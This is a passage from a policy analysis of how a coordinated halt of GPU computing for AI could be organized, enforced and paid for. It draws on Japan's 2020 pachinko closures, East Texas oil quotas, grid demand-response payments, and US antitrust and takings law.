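A host that expected a 10% chance of punishment would give up one month's gain of $22,331 only if the penalty were above $223,000, which is almost as much as it paid for the machines. A host that still owes most of the purchase price may not have that much to lose.

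### What Japan's pachinko parlors did in 2020

Japan's pandemic closures in spring 2020 are a useful test of whether small businesses will close voluntarily when closing costs them money. The government declared a state of emergency on 7 April but could only ask most businesses to close. *COVID-19 in Japan* describes this as a request for *jishuku*, or self-restraint, and calls the results uneven. The most conspicuous holdouts were pachinko parlors, where customers gamble on pinball-like machines.

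Most parlors closed. Miyagi Prefecture (2020) visited 36 on 25 April and found them all shut, although it listed five parlors that needed individual requests. Nara Prefecture (2020) reported that 69 of its 77 parlors had closed by 28 April. Compliance was lower where customers came from places with closed parlors. Ibaraki Prefecture (2020) found 15 of 42 parlors open in towns along its border, with customers coming from the Tokyo area.

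Prefectures then contacted the remaining parlors directly. Nara wrote to its last eight. Ibaraki warned that it would make a formal request and publish names, and Gunma Prefecture (2020) telephoned parlors and delivered notices by hand.

| Prefecture, late April 2020 | Open before direct contact | Still open afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ibaraki | 30 | 2 |
| Gunma | 25 | 9 |
| Nara | 8 | 0 |

Altogether, 52 of these 63 parlors closed without any threat of a fine. Publicity also worked in Osaka, where three of the first six parlors that officials named had closed by the following Monday, according to The Japan Times (2020). Gulf News reported that after Tokyo pressed 156 open locations to close, its governor announced that every parlor in the city had closed.

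The parlors that stayed open tended to be short of cash. Hara (2020) collected data from the web on parlors across Japan for *Stay Home 自由研究「なぜパチンコ屋は閉まらないのか(編集中; 2020/5/4 ver.)」*. Large operators with more cash to spare closed earlier, while some small and medium-sized ones stayed open to keep money coming in. Maruhan, a chain with 318 parlors, had closed more than 200 of them by late April, according to a Bloomberg report in the Macau Daily Times. Akiko Oishi, a former Osaka official who was planning to run for parliament, told Bloomberg that the owners she had spoken to were mostly trying to stay in business.

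Staying open also brought in extra customers. One player in Tokyo told Reuters that his parlor was "more crowded than usual" (China Daily, 2020). Michael Penn, who edits a publication on the Asian gambling industry, said that defiant parlors might profit from their irresponsibility (The World, *Some loud, smoky pachinko parlors defy Japan’s shutdown*, 2020). He expected that some compliant parlors already close to bankruptcy would never reopen.

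Jiji Press' *Many Pachinko Addicts Willing to Cross Prefectural Borders* (2020) reports that 60.5% of former pachinko addicts surveyed said they would have traveled to another prefecture to play if their local parlors had closed. AI customers could switch providers even more easily, because they can rent a GPU anywhere online.

GPU hosts would probably comply less often than the parlors did. Officials could see which parlors were open by walking past, and owners had to face their neighbors. Tokyo and some other prefectures also offered modest payments to small businesses that closed, so the owners did not bear the whole cost. The number of machines limited what a defiant parlor could gain, whereas a GPU host with no spare capacity could still charge 2.5 times as much. Even so, Japan's experience suggests that organizers should contact each holdout directly before assuming it has refused for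 good.

### What a marketplace could do

Organizers could reach many hosts at once by persuading the marketplaces to stop. Vast.ai alone has hundreds of hosts and more than 10,000 listings. According to *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*, it finds customers, bills them and schedules their jobs. Hosts have no established way to message customers on the platform, so a host that Vast.ai removed would have to find new ones. Vast.ai would also have to end existing rentals or wait for them to expire.

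Marketplaces already have contractual power over their hosts. TensorDock can end an agreement with a week's notice, or immediately after a serious breach, in which case it may also seize the host's earlier earnings. It can change its terms by email, and a host that does not leave within 14 days accepts the change. A marketplace with such terms could add a clause about halts before any emergency.

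The marketplace earns more when prices rise. Its 20% fee on the eight-GPU host is $2,333 a month at the normal price and $5,833 at 2.5 times that price. At the higher price, a marketplace could remove 60% of its hosts and still collect its usual income, so it might offer to join the halt partially. If Vast.ai bears the risk on loans to its hosts, it would have another reason to keep them running, since borrowers without income may default.

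A marketplace that removed everyone would also lose business to its rivals, so organizers would need the main marketplaces to stop together. TensorDock's non-exclusive agreement lets hosts advertise elsewhere. It also lets them sell directly to TensorDock's customers if they pay a 10% commission, which is less than the normal fee.

Some networks might have no company that could remove every host. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) describes a peer-to-peer system in which people use idle GPUs to run AI models for others. It pays owners 5.6 cents per million tokens, and its first market is work that a single consumer GPU can handle. Such a network could not replace a large training cluster, but it might keep small models running.

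Marketplaces could reduce their conflict of interest by agreeing to a fixed fee during a halt. If Vast.ai charged 47 cents per GPU-hour, which is 20% of $2.35, it would no longer profit from the price jump. Runpod, which controls its on-demand prices, could refuse to raise them. With either change, the platform would profit less from defiance but would still lose its fee on every machine it switched off.

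## Texas oil, 1930 to 1935: output limits that small producers broke

Oil producers in East Texas came under pressure to limit their output for years, whereas Japan's pachinko parlors had to close for only a few weeks. Many small producers never limited theirs. The more oil the others left in the ground, the more a producer could earn by pumping. The limits began to work only when officials checked the oil as it left the field instead of at the well.

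### A field with a thousand owners

An oil field usually lies under many properties, and oil flows underground toward any well that lowers the pressure. Under the rule of capture, American law gave the oil to whoever brought it to the surface, so an owner who waited could lose oil to a neighbor. Pumping fast also wasted oil by using up the pressure that drives it out of the rock. *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1984) cites federal estimates from the 1920s that competing producers recovered only 20–25% of a field's oil, when controlled production could recover 85–90%.

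Columbus "Dad" Joiner, a 71-year-old prospector who had run out of money, struck oil in East Texas in early October 1930. Foshee (2003), in *Someone get the Governor an Aspirin*, gives the date as 5 October, and the Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *The Oil Wars* gives 3 October. By late January 1931, two more strikes had shown that the field was more than 40 miles long. It was the largest oil field yet discovered anywhere.

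Most big companies had thought the area worthless, so small operators held most of the drilling rights. A well cost about $26,000, a sixth of what one cost in Oklahoma City's deeper field. Libecap and Wiggins count 147 firms in March 1931 and more than 1,000 by early 1933.

The average price of crude oil fell from 95 cents a barrel in January 1931 to 14.1 cents in August, according to Foshee. One operator complained that a barrel sold for ten cents while a bowl of chili cost him fifteen. By August, East Texas was producing 738,035 barrels a day.

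### From appeals to soldiers

Governor Ross Sterling, a former president of Humble Oil, proposed a voluntary limit of 200,000 barrels a day, but it failed. The Texas Railroad Commission, the state's oil regulator, then ordered a limit of 160,000 barrels a day from 1 May 1931. Small producers sued and ignored the order. On 28 July a federal court struck down the order because Texas law let the Commission prevent physical waste of oil but not support the price.

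In neighboring Oklahoma, Governor William Murray warned that he would impose martial law on 1 August. Producers opened their wells fully that day to sell what they could before the shutdown, and Murray sent in troops on 4 August. An AI halt announced several days ahead could set off a similar rush among customers.

Some East Texas operators had shut their wells voluntarily. They met in Tyler on 14 August, and the crowd, which Foshee puts at 1,500, asked Sterling for martial law. These producers were willing to stop if someone made the others stop too.

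Martial law began at 6 a.m. on 17 August, according to the East Texas Chamber of Commerce's *Martial Law in the East Texas Oil Field* (1932). Soldiers and police closed more than 1,600 wells by that night and met little resistance. But some independent producers found illegal ways to keep their oil flowing, according to Stephen F. Austin State University's *The general restored order in East Texas field*.

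The field reopened on 5 September with a limit of 400,000 barrels a day overall and 225 per well. The price jumped to 85 cents a barrel from a low of two cents, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission. That was about six times August's average of 14.1 cents. Each barrel above the quota was now worth far more, and producers pumped extra even with troops in the field.

This illegal output was called "hot oil". The Texas State Library and Archives Commission reports that it sold for as little as three cents a barrel in 1931, when the ordinary price fell as low as ten cents. Buyers could demand a discount because the seller had broken the law. A GPU provider that defied a voluntary halt would break no law, so it might get closer to the full price.

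In February 1932 a federal court ruled that Sterling had exceeded his authority by declaring martial law. That November, a new state law let the Commission limit output to market demand, but output peaked at 1,074,180 barrels a day in May 1933. Interior Secretary Harold Ickes's testimony in the Senate Finance Committee's *Regulation of Shipment of Petroleum in Interstate Commerce and Foreign Commerce* (1937) implies that the legal limit that spring was about 850,000, so producers were exceeding even a generous limit by about a quarter. East Texas crude was selling for 10 to 25 cents a barrel.

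### Who held back and who cheated

Large companies mostly supported the limits and small ones broke them. Libecap and Wiggins identify more than 50 firms that sued over the quotas or appeared on lists of violators between 1931 and 1933, and only one of them was among the 24 largest in the field. Seven firms in one lawsuit had 94 acres between them and were producing 50,000 barrels a day. That is more than 500 barrels an acre, against a field average of ten, and most of the oil was drained from their neighbors.

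Only large firms paid their share of the cost of an umpire to police the quotas. Humble and Gulf, the two largest, offered higher prices to producers that complied and refused to buy oil produced above the quotas. But other refiners were willing to buy it.

Libecap and Wiggins explain the split with a model of how a firm's size affects its incentives. In a simplified version, every firm has the same average cost per barrel, *C*, and each extra barrel produced anywhere in the field raises that cost by *c*, because the pressure falls. If the field produces *Q* barrels and a firm's share of them is *s*, the firm keeps increasing its output until

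**price = *C* + *s* × *Q* × *c*.**

Here *Q* × *c* is the total damage that one extra barrel does to all producers, and the firm bears only its share. If the damage is 50 cents, a firm with 30% of the output bears 15 cents and a firm with 0.1% bears a twentieth of a cent. The small firm therefore pumps almost as though there were no damage.

Debt probably made small producers more tempted to exceed the limits. According to Foshee, many had stretched their finances to drill a well and needed cash to recover what they had spent. They also suspected that the big companies could force prices down and wait for them to go broke. An indebted neocloud might be just as suspicious of a halt organized by Amazon or Microsoft. Libecap and Wiggins compare firms by size, not debt, so their evidence can't separate the effects of debt from those of size.

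### How many firms can agree

Private agreements worked in some other fields. Libecap and Wiggins compare five fields by their effective number of firms, which is one divided by the sum of the squares of the firms' shares. Four firms with equal shares count as four, but if one has 70% of the wells and the other three have 10% each, they count as only 1.9.

| Field | Effective number of firms | What happened |
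|---|---|---|
| Yates, Texas | 1.9 | Private agreement within two months, with full compliance |
| Oklahoma City | 5.0 | Private agreement within a month, but the state had to step in later |
| Hendrick, Texas | 10.0 | No private agreement; full compliance only under state control |
| Seminole, Oklahoma | 14.0 | No private agreement; full compliance only under state control |
| East Texas | 64.6 | Compliance only under military occupation in 1931 and federal controls in 1933 |

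They conclude that private agreements succeeded in fields with fewer than about five effective firms, state enforcement worked in fields with about 10 to 12, and less concentrated fields needed troops. Five fields are too few to set those thresholds precisely, but the number of effective firms explains the results better than drilling costs or field size.

By this measure, AI computing is fairly concentrated. Five companies own 71% of the world's capacity, so the effective number of owners is at most ten, however the other 29% is divided. Judging by the oil record, a private agreement is doubtful but possible at that level of concentration.

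The effective number of firms is a poor guide to defection by small producers, though. In East Texas it fell from 64.6 to 35.3 in the two years when the count of firms rose from 147 to over 1,000. In Oklahoma City, 57 more firms arrived between late 1929 and early 1932, 45 of them with fewer than five wells. The effective number rose only to 6.3, yet violations increased and the private agreement collapsed. An agreement among large cloud providers could also look secure by this measure while new small providers undermined it.

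### From wells to shipments

The Railroad Commission first tried to check every well. Ernest Thompson, one of its three members, told the Senate Finance Committee in 1937 that it gave up once there were five or six thousand. Cheating at the well was quick because the best wells could flow at 1,000 barrels an hour. By December 1932 the quota was 37 barrels a day, so such a well could produce a month's quota in just over an hour. A GPU can't catch up like this, because its owner can't sell the hours when it is off.

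The Commission then barred pipelines, trucks and railroad tank cars from moving oil without a document, called a tender, showing which well had produced it and when. The railroads' lawyers objected that Texas could fine them $1,000 a day for carrying oil without a tender, while federal regulators could fine them $1,000 for refusing freight. Only the federal government could resolve that conflict.

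Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act in June 1933, and in July President Franklin Roosevelt used it to ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas. The price of East Texas crude reached $1 a barrel by the end of September. The ban was only one cause of the increase. Texas had also cut the field's limit by about 300,000 barrels a day in June, and federal officials had begun setting quotas for each state.

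Hot oil continued to leave the field as gasoline. Refiners sold it for half a cent to a cent a gallon less than legal gasoline, whose normal wholesale price was about 5.5 cents. That discount was enough to start price wars across the Middle West.

In the summer of 1934, large companies tried to stabilize the market by buying surplus gasoline from East Texas refiners that promised to use only legal oil. E. B. Swanson, a federal oil official, testified that people called this trying to "buy the ocean", because other refiners kept making gasoline from illegal oil while the companies bought the legal kind. The companies gave up. Paying some GPU providers to stop could fail in the same way if others had idle machines to bring into use, but they would have few in a shortage like that of spring 2026.

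A federal board began checking tenders in East Texas on 23 October 1934, and Swanson said complaints about price wars soon dwindled. On 7 January 1935, the U.S. Supreme Court removed the board's legal basis in *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*. The justices ruled 8–1 that Congress had unconstitutionally given its lawmaking power to the president, according to Ballotpedia's *Panama Refining Co. et al. v. Ryan et al. (1935)*. Congress had let him ban the shipments without setting a policy on when he should.

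Commentators predicted that a flood of hot oil would cut the price from $1 to 25 cents, but Time reported that it was still $1 two weeks later. Congress passed the Connally Hot Oil Act on 22 February, 46 days after the ruling, so the gap in the law was too short to show what would have happened if it had lasted.

The new law banned interstate shipments of oil produced in violation of state limits. Offenders faced a fine of up to $2,000, six months in prison or both, and the government could seize the oil. The law also protected carriers such as railroads from damages for refusing oil without a certificate, and from penalties if they accepted a certificate in good faith.

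For hosts that depend on GPU marketplaces, the marketplaces are the nearest equivalent to the railroads. Like the railroads, they might want legal protection before turning anyone away. A neocloud that signs its own customers could bypass the marketplaces, much as East Texas producers could sell hot oil within the state.

### How well the shipping checks worked

A new board opened in Kilgore in March 1935, according to the National Archives at Fort Worth's *Records of the United States Geologic Survey*. It made enforcement much more manageable. The field had about 22,000 wells, but the federal office received only 6,207 applications in a year to ship oil or its products, or about 17 a day. The federal operation employed 78 people in total, and the checks cost about a tenth of a cent per barrel.

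Officials refused only about 1% of the oil by volume. Ickes took this to mean that people with illegal oil had mostly stopped applying, though he conceded that the figure didn't show how much they would ship without the checks. Prosecutors brought 98 criminal cases that year, and 61 ended in guilty pleas and fines.

Thompson told the senators that hot oil had "just about disappeared". He and the other officials wanted Congress to make the law permanent, so they had reason to describe it as a success. But their own records show that several companies that traded only within Texas refused to hand over records or file reports, and that the Justice Department put off acting against them until Congress had renewed the law.

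Other changes made the limits easier to enforce. National oil production rose by 30% between September 1934 and early 1937 to meet growing demand, so legal producers could sell more at a good price. After some 2,080 lawsuits, engineers had also shown that the field kept its pressure if it produced no more than about 450,000 barrels a day. Thompson said experts now expected to recover four billion barrels instead of two billion, and that complaints from East Texas had stopped. Owners could see that restraint was making them richer. GPU owners in a halt would have no such proof, because they couldn't tell whether the halt had prevented a disaster or there would have been none anyway.

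### What the exemptions cost

Every version of the East Texas limits made allowances for small producers. Sterling's voluntary plan would have let each small operator produce up to 600 barrels a day. If 1,000 firms had each produced that much, their combined output would have been three times his total limit.

The Commission's first order let each 20-acre tract produce at least 100 barrels a day. The field turned out to cover about 130,000 acres, or 6,500 such tracts, so these minimums would have totaled 650,000 barrels a day, far above the limit of 160,000.

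From September 1931 the Commission set quotas per well, which suited small producers because they could raise their share by drilling more wells. For the next year and a half, producers drilled an average of 110 wells a week. By February 1933 small firms had one well for every nine acres, compared with one for every 14 acres at the 24 largest firms. The Commission had to keep cutting the quota per well to hold down total output. A congressional committee later found that the rules had helped cause the drilling of 23,000 unnecessary wells, which cost about $600 million at $26,000 each. Engineers testified that 3,000 wells could have drained the field.

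Texas also gave a special quota of 40 barrels a day to wells that needed pumping, because they cost more to run and produced little. When the ordinary quota fell to 37 barrels in December 1932, owners of free-flowing wells began installing pumps they didn't need, at $3,500 each, to qualify for the extra three barrels. At $1 a barrel, a pump would take more than three years to pay for itself, so they presumably expected the ordinary quota to fall further. By 1937 it had fallen to between 20 and 30 barrels. If all 22,000 wells had then claimed 40, the field would have produced 880,000 barrels a day, almost twice what the engineers considered safe.

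Exempting small GPU operators from a halt could be just as damaging if the rule applied to each server. A neocloud with 5,000 H100s could present them as 625 exempt servers with eight GPUs each. Organizers could prevent this by counting all the GPUs each owner held on a date before they announced the halt. They would still need to find out who owned which GPUs.

### Why a halt would be harder to hold

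Oil producers that obeyed their quotas could still sell some oil at the higher price. A GPU provider that switches everything off has nothing to sell, so only providers that defy the halt benefit from the higher price.

A quota would share the benefit more widely. Suppose every provider switched off half its GPUs and *e* + *h* were 0.5. Rents would quadruple, and each provider would earn twice its normal revenue from half its machines. A provider that ran all its machines would earn four times its normal revenue. Providers would therefore still be tempted to cheat, but they could afford to comply. A quota would look even more like price-fixing than a complete halt would, and it would leave half the machines running.

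The oil limits were also meant to support the price, even when officials had to justify them as preventing waste. They could succeed despite some violations because a small amount of illegally produced "hot oil" lowered the price only slightly. An AI halt could tolerate similar violations if it aimed only to prevent very large training runs, because a few small clusters would be too slow for those, but not if the dangerous model ran on a single server.

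GPU owners have one less reason to defy a halt than Texas oil producers had to break their quotas. A producer that closed its well could permanently lose its oil to a neighbor who kept pumping. A GPU owner that stops loses income and perhaps customers, but it still has its machines when the halt ends.

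## Paying bitcoin miners and data centers to switch off: what compensation would cost

Electricity grids pay some customers, including bitcoin miners and data centers, to switch off when power is short. These payments give some idea of what it would cost to keep GPUs off during a halt, although a grid usually pays for a few hours at a time and a halt could last months.

### What Riot earned from the Texas grid

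Riot Platforms, a bitcoin miner in Texas, received $31.7 million in credits in August 2023 for not using electricity, according to its *Riot Announces August 2023 Production and Operations Updates* (2023). That was more than three times the value of the 333 bitcoins it mined that month, which were worth about $9.3 million at the price the update implies.

Riot received $24.2 million of that money by selling back, at spot prices, some of the power it had bought in advance under long-term contracts. The other $7.4 million came from demand response programs, in which a grid operator pays customers to cut their use on request or to be ready to do so. These figures are Riot's unaudited estimates.

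Riot gave up little in return. It cut its power use by more than 95% at times of peak demand and mined 77 fewer bitcoins (worth about $2.1 million) than in July. The true loss was probably somewhat larger, because Riot had also switched off for part of July.

In July 2022, Riot left 11,717 megawatt-hours of electricity unused and received $9.5 million, or about $811 per megawatt-hour, Fortune (2022) reported. It mined 84 fewer bitcoins than it would have at full power, a loss of about $155 per megawatt-hour.

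Critics object that other electricity customers end up paying. A New York Times investigation in 2023 reported that another miner, Bitdeer, made more than $18 million in four days by staying off during the winter storm of February 2021, and that the money ultimately came from Texans who had endured the storm. The newspaper also commissioned a simulation from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, which estimated that miners' demand raised Texans' electricity bills by nearly 5%. Riot says its shutdowns help prevent blackouts. Both claims can be true, because miners' demand makes power scarcer and switching off removes that demand.

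### How the mid-Atlantic grid pays for a reduction

PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., has a more formal system. Customers can commit up to three years ahead to cutting their electricity use, usually through a specialist company that signs them up and passes on part of the payment. *Load Management and PRD Event Performance Education* (Langbein, 2025) lists the main terms.

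| Term | PJM's rule |
|---|---|
| Baseline | A forecast of what the customer would have used in that hour |
| Notice | 30, 60 or 120 minutes |
| Metering | Hourly, accurate to within 2% |
| Payment per megawatt-hour | At most $1,849, $1,425 or $1,100, with more for shorter notice |
| Penalty per megawatt-hour | About $2,300 in 2027/28, but only in the most serious emergencies |

If a site with a baseline of 10 megawatts cuts its use to two for an hour, PJM pays it for eight megawatt-hours, or at most $11,400 if the site had an hour's notice. PJM uses another baseline, derived from the site's use at past peaks, to judge whether it has kept its long-term commitment. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates PJM, asked in *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C.; Notice of Discussion Topics for Staff Technical Conference* (2011) which of the two baselines better measures what a customer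 would have used.

Customers perform much better in tests than in emergencies. In PJM's two-hour tests, they have delivered more than they promised every year since 2012. But when PJM called on them on six days in the summer of 2025, they delivered only 67% of what they had promised. PJM had not declared the kind of emergency that triggers the $2,300 penalty.

The missing penalty may not be the whole explanation, because most of these events also lasted much longer than a test. But Langbein reminds the companies that sign up customers that customers should not decide for themselves whether a cut is worthwhile, which suggests that some had been doing so. Some GPU owners who are paid to stop would probably make the same calculation.

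### PJM's plan for new data centers

In August 2026 PJM proposed to make some data centers cut their power use whether or not they had volunteered. Under the terms described in Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation* (2026), from June 2027 a new site drawing at least 50 megawatts would have to bring its own new power supply, have PJM secure some for it, or accept being among the first to lose power in a shortage.

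According to the American Public Power Association, these cuts would come before PJM called on the customers it pays to be available. PJM would tell each local utility how much to cut, and the utility and its state would choose the sites. Under a draft from May, the utility would have opened the site's circuit breaker within ten minutes.

PJM planned to pay the sites an hourly rate of half the emergency penalty, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*. That would have been about $1,150 per megawatt-hour if the penalty were $2,300. PJM's board wanted to base the payment on "verified performance", according to GridBeyond, an energy services company.

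Sites could also decline compensation. PJM (2026) notes in its filing that CoreWeave, Crusoe and Nebius are among 38 data center companies that had signed a White House pledge to pay for their own power.

FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October and approved only a registry of large sites. It found that the plan appeared to discriminate against large customers and intruded on the states' control of retail electricity rates, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*. The payments contributed to the rejection because they looked like a retail rate. States may still decide to cut power to data centers first, and FERC commissioner David Rosner urged them to set clear rules, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*.

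Even if PJM's plan had been approved, it would not have required data centers to stop running their GPUs, as an AI halt would. PJM only needs a site to stop drawing power from the grid, so its filing would let data centers switch to backup generators and keep their GPUs running while their owners collected the payment.

### What the eight-GPU host would need

A solvency payment is compensation that just pays the bills of an operator that has stopped. The indebted marketplace host with eight H100s would need $7,836 a month to cover $6,836 for the loan and $1,000 for rack space.

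A matching payment equals what the operator would earn by running at the higher price caused by the halt. If owners withdrew 60% of capacity and the price rose 2.5-fold, the host would need $22,331 a month to be as well off stopped as running.

For a million GPUs owned by hosts like this one, solvency payments would cost about $1.0 billion a month and matching payments about $2.8 billion. Neoclouds together took in roughly $3 billion a month at the end of 2025. Real owners' debts and costs vary, so these totals show only the rough scale.

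A solvency payment would be enough for owners who want to stop but can't afford to. Many pachinko parlor owners in Japan seem to have been in this position. Owners who care only about money would refuse the payment and keep operating.

Idling GPUs costs much more than idling bitcoin machines. If the host's server draws 10 kilowatts all month, it earns about $1,280 per megawatt-hour at normal prices, roughly eight times what Riot gave up in July 2022. The matching payment would be about $3,060 per megawatt-hour, well above PJM's highest rate.

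PJM also pays for far fewer hours. Its six events in 2025 lasted about 39 hours in total. A server in Baltimore that switched off for all of them would have earned its owner at most about $560 at the one-hour-notice rate, less than a day's matching payment.

### Why the last operators cost the most

Each owner that stops makes capacity scarcer, so the remaining owners can earn more and therefore demand more compensation to stop. The next table applies the price formula with *e* + *h* = 1.

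| Capacity withdrawn | Price per GPU-hour | Matching payment per host, monthly | Cost per million idle GPUs, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | $2.35 | $8,332 | $1.0 billion |
| 60% | $5.88 | $22,331 | $2.8 billion |
| 90% | $23.50 | $92,323 | $11.5 billion |
| 95% | $47.00 | $185,646 | $23.2 billion |

Compensation would grow even faster if customers were less willing to cut back. With *e* + *h* at 0.5, withdrawing 60% of capacity would already raise the host's matching payment to about $57,300. The solvency payment would stay at $7,836 in every case because the host's bills don't depend on the rental price.

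With 90% of machines idle, the payments would total about seven times what customers had been spending on the whole market. Any one host would earn $92,323 more by running, but only a few could earn that much at once. If half of the idle machines came back, the price would fall from ten times its old level to less than twice.

This also gives owners a reason to hold out. If organizers could sign hosts up one by one and pay each only what running was worth when it joined, the average payment on the way to 90% would be about $22,900 a month. But a host that expects the price to rise will wait. Promising everyone the same final rate would remove the reason to wait but commit organizers to paying every host $92,323.

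Larger holdouts have slightly less bargaining power per GPU. Suppose a neocloud with 5% of the market is deciding whether to join when 90% has already stopped. If its machines are among those being paid to sit idle, restarting them would raise the remaining supply from 10% to 15% and cut the price to 6.7 times its level before the halt. A host that restarted eight GPUs would not noticeably change the price.

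Organizers could avoid much of this cost by persuading customers to stop as well. If demand fell by 70% while owners withdrew 60% of capacity, the price would drop to $1.76. The host would then need only about $6,000 to be as well off stopped as running. That is less than its solvency payment, so covering its bills would be enough.

### Ways to lower the bill

Before an emergency, a host might agree for a small payment to stop during one, if it thinks an emergency is unlikely. Suppose it expects a 2% chance each year of a one-month halt in which 90% of capacity stops. If organizers promise to replace its normal earnings during the halt, it gives up a windfall of about $84,000 by stopping. A 2% chance of that windfall is worth about $1,680 a year, or $140 a month.

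For a million GPUs, such retainers would cost $210 million a year. A host that considered the emergency less likely would accept less, and none could hold out for more after signing. But when the halt came, each host would have an $84,000 incentive to break its promise. PJM plans to count poor performance against the companies that sign up its customers when those companies next offer to sell reductions. That threat works because PJM expects to need reductions again, whereas an AI halt might happen only once.

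Organizers might not have to pay providers for a promise to stop. PJM's plan would have let data centers connect to the grid without their own power supply if they accepted interruptions. A marketplace could similarly list GPUs only from providers who promise to stop in an emergency.

**Loan holidays.** If the host's lender suspended repayments, the host would need only $1,000 a month for rack rent. Interest would still accrue, at about $2,333 a month early in the loan. Organizers could pay both for $3,333 a month, less than half the solvency payment. For a million GPUs, the cost would fall from $980 million a month to about $417 million.

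A loan holiday reduces the matching payment much less. Even if the lender waived the interest for a host that stopped, the host would still need about $20,000 a month to match what it could earn by running.

Paying hosts only after a verified shutdown would stop them from taking the money and continuing to operate. But a host with little cash can't wait a month for $7,836, so weekly payments of about $1,800 would help. Verification would be difficult because an electricity meter can't show what a server is computing, and a meter on the grid connection would miss power from a generator. A host could also move its GPUs elsewhere and present an empty rack. Inspectors might have to seal the machines or take them into storage.

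**Buying the machines.** The host paid $250,000 for its GPUs. Matching payments would exceed that after a little over 11 months at $22,331 a month, or after less than three months at $92,323 a month. Buying therefore suits a long halt better, and the buyer might recover part of the price by reselling the machines afterwards. A million GPUs would cost about $31 billion at the host's price.

Owners would probably ask for more once the halt had begun, since buyers who wanted to defy the halt would pay extra for a machine that could earn $22,331 a month, so organizers could agree on a price with owners beforehand. Sellers might still spend the money on new GPUs, so the purchase contract would have to forbid them from buying any during the halt.

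### Inflated baselines and companies that want to be paid

Compensating people for activity they give up encourages them to exaggerate how much they would have done. Rumford Paper, a mill in Maine, normally generated much of its own electricity. The mill ran its generator less while the New England grid was setting the mill's baseline, so it drew more power from the grid. It then resumed its usual generation and collected payments for the drop in grid use. After a FERC investigation, Rumford agreed in 2013 to pay a $10 million penalty.

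A GPU host could inflate its baseline by renting its own machines through another account. Basing the baseline on marketplace records from several months before the halt was announced would make this harder. Plans for future growth would be a worse basis for payment because they can change sharply. PJM had intended to buy about 6,800 megawatts of extra supply, but the target could fall to 630 after utilities lowered their forecasts for data centers and other large customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

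Solvency payments don't depend on past use, but they reward debt. The host with a loan would receive almost eight times as much as one that owned the same GPUs outright. An owner that expected such payments would have a reason to borrow as much as possible.

Compensation could also attract new owners. Governments have had this problem when buying out fishing boats to prevent overfishing. Colin Clark, Gordon Munro and Rashid Sumaila (2005) showed in a theoretical model that fishers who expect a buyout invest in more boats beforehand, which can undo its benefits. If GPU owners expected matching payments, some would buy machines just to be paid for leaving them off.

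A cutoff date would prevent most of this, but organizers would need a list of owners, and PJM's new registry would not provide one. The registry's threshold is 50 megawatts, or about 40,000 H100s at the host's power use, so it would miss marketplace hosts and many neoclouds.

Some of the money would go to companies that were about to fail anyway. It may not be wasted, because a failed company's GPUs would probably keep running under a new owner. But organizers only need the machines to stay off, so they could let the company go bankrupt and pay the lender that takes over its GPUs. The lender might accept less than the original owner would.

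Identifying deserving applicants also takes time that an emergency might not allow. The US government lent about $800 billion to small businesses during the pandemic and forgave most of the loans. David Autor and colleagues (2022) estimate that only 23–34% of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. They attribute the poor targeting partly to the lack of systems for getting money quickly to those who needed it.

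### Why large clouds can't simply pay their rivals

The large clouds could afford to pay small providers to stop and might want them to, if only to avoid losing customers to them. But the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and paying a competitor to keep capacity off the market looks much like one.

The closest precedent is *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), in which the Supreme Court upheld the criminal convictions of oil companies that had agreed to buy up surplus gasoline. In 1935 and 1936, large companies each agreed to buy from particular independent refiners so that cheap gasoline wouldn't pull down prices in the Midwest. The companies said federal officials had known of and approved the purchases, but the Court ruled that informal approval gave no immunity.

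Large cloud providers could argue that they wanted to prevent a disaster and that higher prices were only a side effect. That might persuade a court to look more closely at their reasons, but safety is a weak defense on its own. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to bid against each other on price and claimed that competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition.

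Companies could ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would challenge an agreement on antitrust grounds. During the pandemic, the department aimed to answer such requests within seven days. A favorable answer would not stop customers from suing for three times their losses. The Defense Production Act offers better protection because it lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement between companies for national defense, and gives companies that follow the agreement a legal defense against antitrust claims. FEMA, the federal emergency agency, used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment.

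AI developers could keep paying for GPUs they had reserved and leave them idle, which is much easier to defend than a payment between competitors. But neither these payments nor Nvidia's guarantees would help a host that rents GPUs by the hour to many small customers.

### When the government would have to pay

If the government ordered GPU owners to stop, they might claim compensation under the Takings Clause. Their chances would depend largely on whether the government took control of the machines or just told the owners to switch them off.

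Two cases from the Second World War illustrate the difference between seizing a business and ordering it to close. The US government seized coal mines in 1943 to prevent a strike, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) the Supreme Court made it compensate one owner for losses during the seizure. The government had also ordered gold mines to close so that their workers could move to more useful mines. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Court ruled that the government owed the gold mine owners nothing because it had never taken possession of the mines.

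The gold was still in the ground after the war, but a GPU owner permanently loses the hours when its machine is off, and the machine keeps aging. If the cost of the host's $250,000 purchase is spread over five years, it loses about $4,200 in value each month. A court could consider that loss, along with the owner's reasonable expectations and the purpose of the order, under the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). Owners rarely win under that test, and they would find it especially hard to win over a short shutdown meant to prevent a catastrophe.

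Businesses that closed during the pandemic mostly lost similar claims. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled in *Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf* (2020) that the governor's closure order was not a taking, because it was temporary and protected public health. Landlords had more success in *Darby Development Co. v. United States* (2024), where a federal appeals court let them pursue a claim over the national eviction ban, which had forced them to keep tenants who weren't paying. A GPU owner under a shutdown order would be more like the closed businesses, since nobody else would be using its property.

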